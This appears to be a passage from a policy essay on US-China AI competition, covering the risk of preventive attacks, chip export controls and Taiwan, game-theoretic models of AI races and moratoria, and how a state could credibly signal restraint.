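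The model is about sabotage, which need not mean war. Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage of American AI projects, while Burdette and Demelash call the probability of war low. These forecasts seem far apart but may be compatible, because most sabotage could be covert, and most covert sabotage might go unanswered. Both forecasts are the judgements of a few analysts, and there appears to be no large expert survey on the likelihood of a preventive attack over AI.

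### What Beijing seems to believe about AGI

If an attack depends on leaders who think AGI will be decisive, it matters whether the Chinese government thinks so. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS, considers four interpretations of what China is doing and concludes that its approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

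Other China watchers broadly agree. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to make use of AI rather than reach AGI, and were developing everything from chips to applications. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest rather than an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They think using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that freely available Chinese models could win influence abroad over the long run.

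An essay in a collection from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats AI as militarily important and says no major power wants to fall behind. It also argues that no country can manage some of the worst risks alone, including those from autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyber operations. In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. This doesn't look like the behaviour of a government that expects to be at a rival's mercy within a few years.

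Chinese scholars who write in English may be more conciliatory than the army's planners. Beliefs can also change quickly. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out. If so, Chinese leaders' beliefs should roughly match the facts. They would stay calm if AGI arrived gradually, but an intelligence explosion would alarm them soon after it began.

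Their scepticism lowers the risk of an attack now, but could raise it later if it persists despite contrary evidence. Delaney suggests that if large language models do lead to superintelligence while China still doubts that they will, China may be left working on other designs that need less computing power. China would then realise its mistake late, which is the danger *The Manhattan Trap* warns about.

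According to Mazarr, American officials and AI executives assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. An unexpected Chinese breakthrough would challenge that assumption much more abruptly than another American success would challenge the beliefs of anyone in Beijing.

### Should the United States plan for a strike?

Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, wants the US government to think about such a breakthrough in advance, and suggests it could come from China's strength in robotics. According to 华侨网, Stokes said in September 2026 that bodies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify acting against a Chinese project.

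That question is sensible but may have no good answer. The report itself warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. If so, no satellite picture or stolen document could show that China was about to reach it, and a president would have to decide from disputed technical judgements.

The French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes's report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

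A government can rehearse an intervention, as Stokes recommends, without committing itself to an attack. American officials studied an attack on China in 1963 and 1964, found that it would achieve little, and dropped the idea. An honest exercise about attacking data centres might end the same way, once the players had to name the targets, estimate how soon China could rebuild and say what they would do if it hit back.

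But the officials of the 1960s considered strikes in secret. 华侨网 acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy, but objects that discussing such strikes openly makes the atmosphere more hostile. Chinese planners may also find it hard to tell whether an American exercise is meant to test the option of a strike or to prepare for one. And attacking China is more dangerous than it was in 1964, because China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons.

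## Chip export controls and Taiwan

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by limiting the chips it can buy. Some people support these export controls because they want to win the AI race, and others because they want to be able to stop it. The controls also affect the most dangerous dispute between the two countries, because factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

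### What the controls restrict

The current policy comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case whether an American company may sell China Nvidia's H200 or a weaker chip. The seller has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it ships to customers in the United States. Officials deny by default applications to sell anything stronger, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

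The number of licences is a poor guide to how many chips reach China. EconoTimes (2026) reports that American officials licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the government's records list those chips as "Approved, not shipped". *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them.

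Congress may soon tighten the rules. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, make companies track their chips to catch smugglers, and push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. It had not passed by 9 December. Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure in 2025, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

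Officials have mostly given competitive reasons for the controls. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The January rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The rule does not list loss of control over AI among its reasons.

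Money has mattered too. The January rule loosened the controls, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee paid to the US government. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump said the sales would "support American jobs" and benefit taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Kessler later pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

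### One policy with several defences

Anthropic defends the export controls as a way to keep a lead, while *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, defends them as nonproliferation. The paper compares advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, and argues that governments should know where the chips are and keep them from terrorists and rogue states. MIRI's verified halt also depends on knowing where the chips are, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they can find them.

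*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the China technology specialist Paul Triolo, traces chip export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development by restricting computing hardware. Triolo writes that supporters of compute governance first worried about misuse of AI in general and later focused on China.

The tracking requirement in the defence bill would serve all three purposes, but a ban on sales might not. If Chinese companies bought American chips with built-in trackers, inspectors could later use the trackers to count the chips. Companies that can't buy American chips will use more Chinese ones, which would have no American trackers. A ban may therefore help the United States keep its lead while making a halt harder to verify. MIRI's halt would also limit American training, which the current controls don't restrict.

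### How the controls could lead to war over Taiwan

China buys many chips from Taiwan, so a war that stopped production there would hurt China too. Cutting China off from the best chips weakens this reason for restraint, but probably not by much. Suppose a war would do China 100 units of damage, 10 of them from losing Taiwanese chips. If the controls had already removed a third of those chips' value to China, the war would still do about 97 units of damage. The largest losses would come from the fighting, sanctions and lost trade, and Taiwan still sells China ordinary chips for phones and cars.

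The controls could also make Taiwan's factories a target. Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. A blockade would slow both countries' AI projects if they depended equally on those chips, but under the controls it would mainly slow American ones.

A blockade would also give China a limited physical way to slow American AI without firing at the American mainland. Delaney thought China had no such option. However, American companies would keep the chips they already had, so a blockade would barely slow a project a few months from superintelligence. It makes sense only if China expects the race to last for years, in which case China also has time to build its own chips. New factories in Arizona will gradually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan,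 which could tempt Beijing to act before the factories are ready.

China has less reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories because it probably couldn't make the best chips in them, even if it captured them intact. The factories need machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States, as well as thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work.

Finally, the controls may convince Chinese leaders that the United States is hostile. Triolo points out that Washington has justified the controls by citing military uses, although the companies that develop China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold back China's whole economy, they may expect less from any settlement over Taiwan.

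### How the controls could keep the peace

If chip export controls slow China's AI project, American leaders have less reason to launch a preventive attack on it. The controls have had some effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap.

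Chip export controls put China further behind, which gives it more reason to attack if its leaders expect the American lead to become decisive. The controls also make an American attack less likely. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether Beijing believes that AI can give a decisive advantage.

The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. So far it has relaxed them for money. The US government took a 25% fee on H200 sales, and there is no sign that China promised anything on AI safety in return. The defence bill would make such a trade harder by giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips, although a president who could not lift the controls quickly might be able to demand more for lifting them.

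### Is this 1941 again?

Critics of the controls often compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's funds, which soon cut off its oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' supply in storage. Its leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

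Chip export controls resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan in some ways. As in 1941, the United States controls something that a rival in Asia badly wants and can't quickly replace, and the main alternative source is on nearby islands, the Dutch East Indies then and Taiwan now. Some historians think President Roosevelt did not intend to cut off all oil when he froze Japan's assets, and that officials did so by refusing to release the money to pay for it. Japanese planners still had to work with the oil they had left.

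Under the American oil embargo of 1941, Japan's navy would have become weaker every month that it waited, because ships burn oil. Chips keep working for years, and China's computing power keeps growing under the export controls. Suppose China has a quarter as much computing power as the United States. If China's grows by half each year and America's doubles, after two years China will have more than twice as much as it has now, but only about 14% as much as the United States. This relative decline would frighten Chinese leaders only if they thought relative computing power would decide which country dominated the other.

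Japan was also desperate for the oil, while China has turned away some of the chips it could have bought. In August 2026 it approved the first H200 deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was understood to have American permission to buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. A government that feared ruin without American chips would probably have let in as many as it could get.

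China can also pressure the United States without fighting. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and weapons, and by May 2025 it had restricted their export in response to American controls. Japan had nothing comparable to withhold. Above all, the United States and China now both have nuclear weapons.

The risks of war from racing and from trying to stop would be much closer if the United States cut off almost all chips and chipmaking equipment and Chinese factories could not replace the lost supply. The defence bill would be a step towards such a cutoff because it would restrict equipment. Even then, China would need to believe that waiting was too dangerous.

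### What seems to drive Beijing

China's Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since it took power in 1949, long before the island had a chip industry. The chipmaker TSMC was founded in 1987. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and does not mention technology.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen the existing dispute over Taiwan, making a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war. This is more plausible than China invading to get chips, because a crisis could start for reasons unrelated to chips, such as an election or a collision at sea.

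Beijing's main aim on chips appears to be self-sufficiency. Limiting imports of the H200 gives Chinese chipmakers customers and makes future American controls less harmful. This policy takes years to work and a war would badly disrupt it, so it doesn't look like preparation for an early attack. Triolo doubts that officials in Beijing have thought through the claim that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, the danger Triolo warns about over Taiwan will grow should officials come to believe the claim, but there is little evidence that the claim guides their decisions today.

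### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in a revision that also covers biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence, essential information networks or core government work.

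The draft would not restrict most of the trade. According to AsiaOne, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and technology already released openly would be exempt. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, while the ministry collected comments until 15 November.

Chinese officials, like American officials, have given several reasons for their controls. The commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not aimed at any specific country, while Reuters presented it as part of the competition with Washington. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, says Beijing is trying to balance several priorities, including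 security risk and the competitiveness of Chinese models.

These controls are unlikely to frighten Washington, because American companies have better models and don't depend on Chinese ones. The rare-earth controls had a much larger effect. When China greatly expanded them in October 2025, it cited national security and nonproliferation. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day, and the two countries agreed to a truce three weeks later.

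### Does the motive matter to the other side?

These cases suggest that governments respond first to how a control affects them. China's stated reasons for its rare-earth controls did not soften the American response, and Beijing's complaints about American chip controls are also largely about their effects. In July 2026, when Congress was considering the new restrictions, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An American official who sincerely feared loss of control over AI could not have prevented that reaction by saying so.

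America's motive matters more when China decides how to respond. If the United States restricts chips because it fears unsafe AI, China could expect relief in return for accepting limits and inspections. If the aim is superiority, nothing China does about safety will help, and it should focus on making its own chips. Events in 2026 have given Chinese leaders little reason to try safety concessions, since Washington allowed the H200 sales for a fee and Congress may now ban stronger chips. They would learn more about American motives from a published list of conditions for lifting the ban, especially if American companies had to meet the same conditions.

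## When caution lowers the risk: models of the race

Whether China or the United States would gain by accepting limits on AI depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when it is in a state's own interest not to build the most powerful AI, or to build it more slowly. Results differ between models of an AI race, mostly because researchers make different assumptions about how dangerous racing is and how much danger a second racer adds.

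### One race with four outcomes

Suppose two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth −50, and an AI disaster is worth −1,000 to each. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, which has probability *p*. If both race, a disaster has probability *r*, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

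A state that races alone can therefore expect 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. The rival that holds back can expect −50(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or −50 − 950*p*. If both race, each gets 25 on average when they avoid disaster, so each can expect 25(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, or 25 − 1,025*r*.

| *p* | *r* | Race alone | Hold while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
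| 5% | 7% | 45 | −97.5 | −46.75 | Always race |
| 10% | 12% | −10 | −145 | −98 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% | 20% | −10 | −145 | −180 | Always hold back |
| 5% | 15% | 45 | −97.5 | −128.75 | Do the opposite of the rival |

With risks of 5% and 7%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each gets −46.75, whereas each would get 0 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other but would both do better if both stayed silent.

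With risks of 10% and 12%, each state does best by matching the other, racing if the other races and holding back if it holds back. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but each can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race, and that part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding an escalation caused by overestimating the other side's threat.

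With risks of 10% and 20%, a second racer adds so much danger that a state should hold back even if its rival races. The remaining case is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers drive straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

In this example, a country does best to hold back when its rival does, provided *p* is above about 9%. That threshold depends on how bad the disaster is: it would be about 1% for a disaster worth −10,000 and 33% for one worth −200. No government can measure the risk of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell 5% from 10%, so two sensible advisers could look at the same evidence and disagree about which game their country is playing.

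### How much trust holding back requires

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The risks they list are war, loss of control and danger to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence would also have an overwhelming advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. This danger makes winning worth less. If winning were worth 50 in the example, racing alone at a 5% risk would have an expected payoff of −2.5, and the prisoner's dilemma in the top row would become a trust dilemma.

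In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In a trust dilemma, however, restraint is rational only if a state is confident enough that its rival will also hold back.

A state may need to be very confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With risks of 10% and 12%, racing leaves a state 10 worse off than holding back if its rival holds back, but 47 better off if its rival races. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to do so.

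Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will cooperate too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

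Their conclusion depends on racing alone being much worse than mutual restraint. In the worked example, it is only slightly worse, so a little suspicion is enough to start a race. If the disaster were twice as bad, at −2,000, racing alone would be worth −110, and the confidence needed for restraint would fall from 82% to about 20%. A government that is barely persuaded of the danger therefore needs nearly perfect inspections, though it can tolerate much more doubt once it is firmly persuaded.

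### When the fear of disaster drops out

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for both dilemmas. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will develop AGI first even if both choose the baseline pace, so the model covers going more slowly but not stopping.

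Suppose that being first is worth 80 more than being second, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 to that country. If the expected shared harm from accelerating is less than 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 16, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma.

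Holding back against a country that accelerates is never the best choice in this model, because the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the worked example, this means setting *r* equal to *p*, so that a second racer doesn't make the disaster more likely. Racing against a racer is then 75(1 − *p*) better than holding back, however terrible the disaster. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

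*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the same assumption and finds that how large a prize a state needs before it will deploy a dangerous AGI does not depend on how bad a disaster would be, because waiting does not make disaster any less likely. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this to the United States and China. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more.

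That result holds only if the rival will certainly go ahead and starting a second project adds no risk. Both assumptions are doubtful. A second project creates a second system that could escape, and it hurries the first project. If the rival would stop when its competitor stopped, waiting would prevent the disaster.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma in a different way. It assumes that governments value being ahead more than being safe, and that safety work slows progress. Any state that pauses alone then becomes less secure by definition, and competition pushes safety down to the minimum.

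### If the race lasts more than one round

States can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The countries can agree to go slowly and threaten to speed up permanently if either one cheats.

This example uses the earlier gain of 16, assumes that acceleration brings an expected shared harm of 10, and leaves out any profits along the way. A country that cheats gains 6 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, both countries accelerate from then on, and the country that cheated ends up 10 worse off than if it had kept the agreement. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if AGI is more than 62.5% likely to arrive in that round.

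A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and speed up in response. If that takes a month, AGI is very unlikely to arrive within one round, and the agreement should hold. If it takes a year and AI systems are already improving themselves, the response may come too late to matter. Faster detection can help an agreement hold even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous AI is.

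### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, examines how bad loss of control would have to be before states chose a moratorium out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. The 15% is based on expert surveys, in which median estimates of extinction itself are often closer to 5%.

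Suppose two hostile states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both have a fairly clear idea of what superintelligence requires. By their formulas, both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is far ahead, the two rivals may disagree about pausing. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause whatever its rival does once the catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. The trailing state keeps racing until the catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

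Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage. If that uncertainty doubles, the thresholds for equally capable states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Announcing that superintelligence is certain and everyone knows how to build it would make pausing less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that governments are worried, but not that they are worried enough to give up a chance of supremacy.

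The moratorium in the model also doesn't end the contest. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and takes the winner's advantage. This removes the danger of an accident but not of domination, so a state that expected to lose would still have the reason for a preventive attack that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. A moratorium would remove that reason only if it prevented either state from winning or made losing bearable.

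### Hostility, close races and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait to learn more or use what it has. If it uses the technology, it can choose a powerful version that is more likely to win or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster for both sides.

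In this model, greater enmity, meaning how much a state minds its rival winning, never lowers the risk of disaster. Russia might cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Britain probably would not. In the worked example, with risks of 10% and 12%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 82% confident that its rival will too. If the rival were friendly enough that losing was worth 50 instead of −50, the state would need only about 9% confidence. Better relations between Washington and Beijing could therefore make racing less likely even if neither side learned anything new about AI.

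How a lead affects the risk of disaster depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the weaker one is. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly. A runner slightly too far behind to win honestly has the strongest reason to cheat. Disaster is therefore more likely when a hostile and capable state is behind than when it has caught up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one has little hope, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

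On these assumptions, an American lead large enough to leave China no realistic hope of catching up might make an AI accident less likely, but a lead of a few months over a hostile and capable China could make one more likely. A very large lead would also give China the strongest motive for a preventive attack, a risk the model leaves out.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Playing a game is very different from running a government, but the experiment at least showed that real people feel the pressure the models assume.

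In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. Suppose the two states in the worked example trust each other enough to hold back when the risk of disaster is 10% if one races and 12% if both do. Researchers then find better ways to control AI, which reduce those risks to 5% and 7%. Racing is now best for each state whatever the other does, so both race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 7%. If further research reduced the risk with two racers to 3%, both would still race, and the chance of disaster would fall to 3%.

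Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because states that are already racing recklessly have less caution to give up. Safety research is most likely to backfire when states are holding back because they fear the technology. This suggests that a pause agreed out of fear could end as soon as control methods improved.

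Competition among companies can have similar effects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A government that held back but left a crowded industry alone might therefore change less than its rival expected.

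### When revealing capabilities helps

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether states behave more safely when they know how capable their rivals are. States compete less when they discover a large gap between them, but may cut safety drastically when they discover they are nearly level, because a small advantage could settle the race.

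The balance between these effects depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead wins the race, not how much power the winner gains. In their model, a state gains speed by giving up safety. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 20 percentage points, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60% when decisiveness is low, say 2 in their formula. When decisiveness is 20, the chance rises to about 98%, so each state has a strong reason to cut safety a little more than the other.

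In one model of the race, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Secrecy about capabilities influenced Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Secrecy looks worse in other models, which let developers respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, found that a low risk of disaster sustains endless racing between two firms, while a high risk rules it out. It also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to pace themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the secrecy that arises when companies' internal systems are ahead of the ones they have released, so that rivals see a new capability only after a delay.

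In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses its level of safety only once. Seeing a rival slow down therefore cannot reassure a state, although learning that the rival is close to finishing can alarm it. If states can watch each other continuously, openness also lets each one check that the other is still holding back. It may therefore be safest to reveal how fast a project is moving rather than how close it is to finishing, though in practice the same inspection might reveal both.

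### From accidents to attacks

Most of these models measure haste or accidents and include war only indirectly, if at all. Abraham and colleagues include great-power instability in the shared harm from acceleration, along with misuse and loss of control. Stafford and colleagues count accidental escalation among the possible disasters, for example when an AI adviser wrongly reports an imminent attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state may attack to prevent a rival's progress but leave that danger out of their model. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat, which excludes the fear of extinction that motivates supporters of a halt.

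Historical studies of arms races address war more directly, but they disagree. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, early studies found that rapid arming and war tended to go together. Later studies found no such link for short bursts of arming, races that involved nuclear build-ups, or races between bitter rivals. The later findings are mildly reassuring because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but no past arms race threatened to end with one side in permanent control.

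Root models conflict directly, starting with a basic game of mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the growing risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

Repeated play supports restraint in the RAND model of acceleration but undermines it in Root's model, probably because each round in Root's brings the two sides closer to a breakthrough that could disarm one of them.

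Suppose a state in the worked example can also hold back and attack its rival's project, with an 80% chance of stopping it and a 4% chance of starting a war as bad as the AI disaster. The risk of war lowers the state's expected payoff by 40. If the rival was going to race alone at a 10% risk of disaster, the state's expected payoff from attacking is 0.2 × −145 − 40 = −69. If the rival was going to hold back anyway, it is −40.

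With risks of 5% and 7%, the state never attacks, because it would always do better by racing. With risks of 10% and 12%, it attacks if it thinks its rival is more than about 51% likely to race. With risks of 10% and 20%, where holding back had seemed best in every case, it attacks if it thinks that chance is above about 34%. A state that sees AI as more dangerous is more willing both to hold back and to attack a rival that might race.

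If both governments see risks of 10% and 20% and know that they agree, neither races and neither has anything to attack. But if one government sees those risks and the other sees 5% and 7%, the more confident government races. The more worried one expects payoffs of −145 from waiting, −180 from racing and −69 from attacking, so it attacks. In most of the models, both states have the same view of the danger, so this situation doesn't arise.

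These payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If an attack had more than about a 12% chance of starting a war as bad as the AI disaster, even the more worried government would wait. That government could easily think the chance was that high if its rival had nuclear weapons, unless it believed the attack would stay secret or the rival would not dare to respond.

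## What restraint can achieve

A government that fears a preventive attack can try to make one seem unnecessary by holding back. It can decline to build the most powerful AI, build it more slowly, or build it and promise not to use it to dominate others. This helps less if a rival can't see the restraint, doesn't believe it, or can exploit it.

| What the government does | Can a rival see it? | Can a rival believe it will last? | Can a rival exploit it? |
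|---|---|---|---|
| Does not build | Mostly, if it can track large stocks of chips | Only for as long as a restart would take | Yes, by building alone |
| Builds more slowly | Hardly, without access to the developer | Only while inspectors keep watching | Yes, by catching up |
| Promises not to use an advantage | Not until the advantage exists | With great difficulty | Barely, because the government keeps its lead |

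The most credible forms of restraint are also the easiest to exploit. A country that dismantles its largest data centres has clearly given something up, but a rival that keeps building gains from it. American leaders might readily promise not to use superintelligence against others, because the promise requires no sacrifice today, and Chinese leaders might dismiss it for the same reason.

### Promises about a power nobody has yet

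Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean only a promise not to use an advantage. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if AI made that easy. They present this reassurance as self-interest, since a preventive war would harm the United States too. They also note that the country sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

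A government can make a promise more believable by accepting a loss or the risk of one. It can do this in four ways, which differ in when the loss occurs and whether the government's later behaviour changes its size.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to mobilise troops |
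| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the payment by keeping its promise | Leaving assets with a third country |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose American leaders would lose 100 in a preventive war. If they avoided it, aggressive leaders would go on to gain 500 by dominating China, while restrained leaders would gain nothing more. Restrained leaders would therefore accept a sunk cost of up to 100 to avoid the war, and aggressive leaders would accept up to 600. Any cost high enough to put off the aggressive leaders would also put off the restrained ones, so China would learn nothing from seeing the United States bear it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

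Tied hands and reducible costs can work, but only if leaders would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as an aggressor would gain, which is 500 in this example. China would still not know which kind of leaders it faced, but neither kind would profit from trampling it.

A state that breaks an agreement is unlikely to suffer much from the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

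Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Another danger is type shift, in which a president makes a promise sincerely but a successor, who inherits the power to break it, may do so.

### How much reassurance is enough?

A promise of restraint can prevent an attack even if the rival only partly believes it. Suppose the rival thinks American leaders are restrained today but may turn aggressive once they have the advantage. In Patell and Guest's model, it refrains from attacking if it puts the chance of that change at no more than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, where *c* is what it would lose by fighting a preventive war and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what it would lose if the United States trampled it.

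The same formula gives the threshold for *q*, the chance of a ruinous shift in power, in the bargaining example at the start. State A could expect 190 from peace if B's project failed, 100 from peace if it succeeded, and 140 from war. Compared with peace in which B's project failed, A was 50 worse off if it attacked and 90 worse off if B succeeded. Dividing 50 by 90 gives a threshold of about 0.56.

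As before, *q* combines the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to trample others. Building more slowly, or not at all, lowers the chance that the United States is on course for such an advantage, while a promise lowers only the chance that it would trample others.

Suppose a visible breakthrough has convinced China that each of the first two chances is 95%, and it sees a 70% chance that the United States would trample it. Then *q* is about 63%, and China attacks. If American promises lower the 70% to 60%, *q* falls to about 54% and China waits, so a modest gain in trust would prevent a war.

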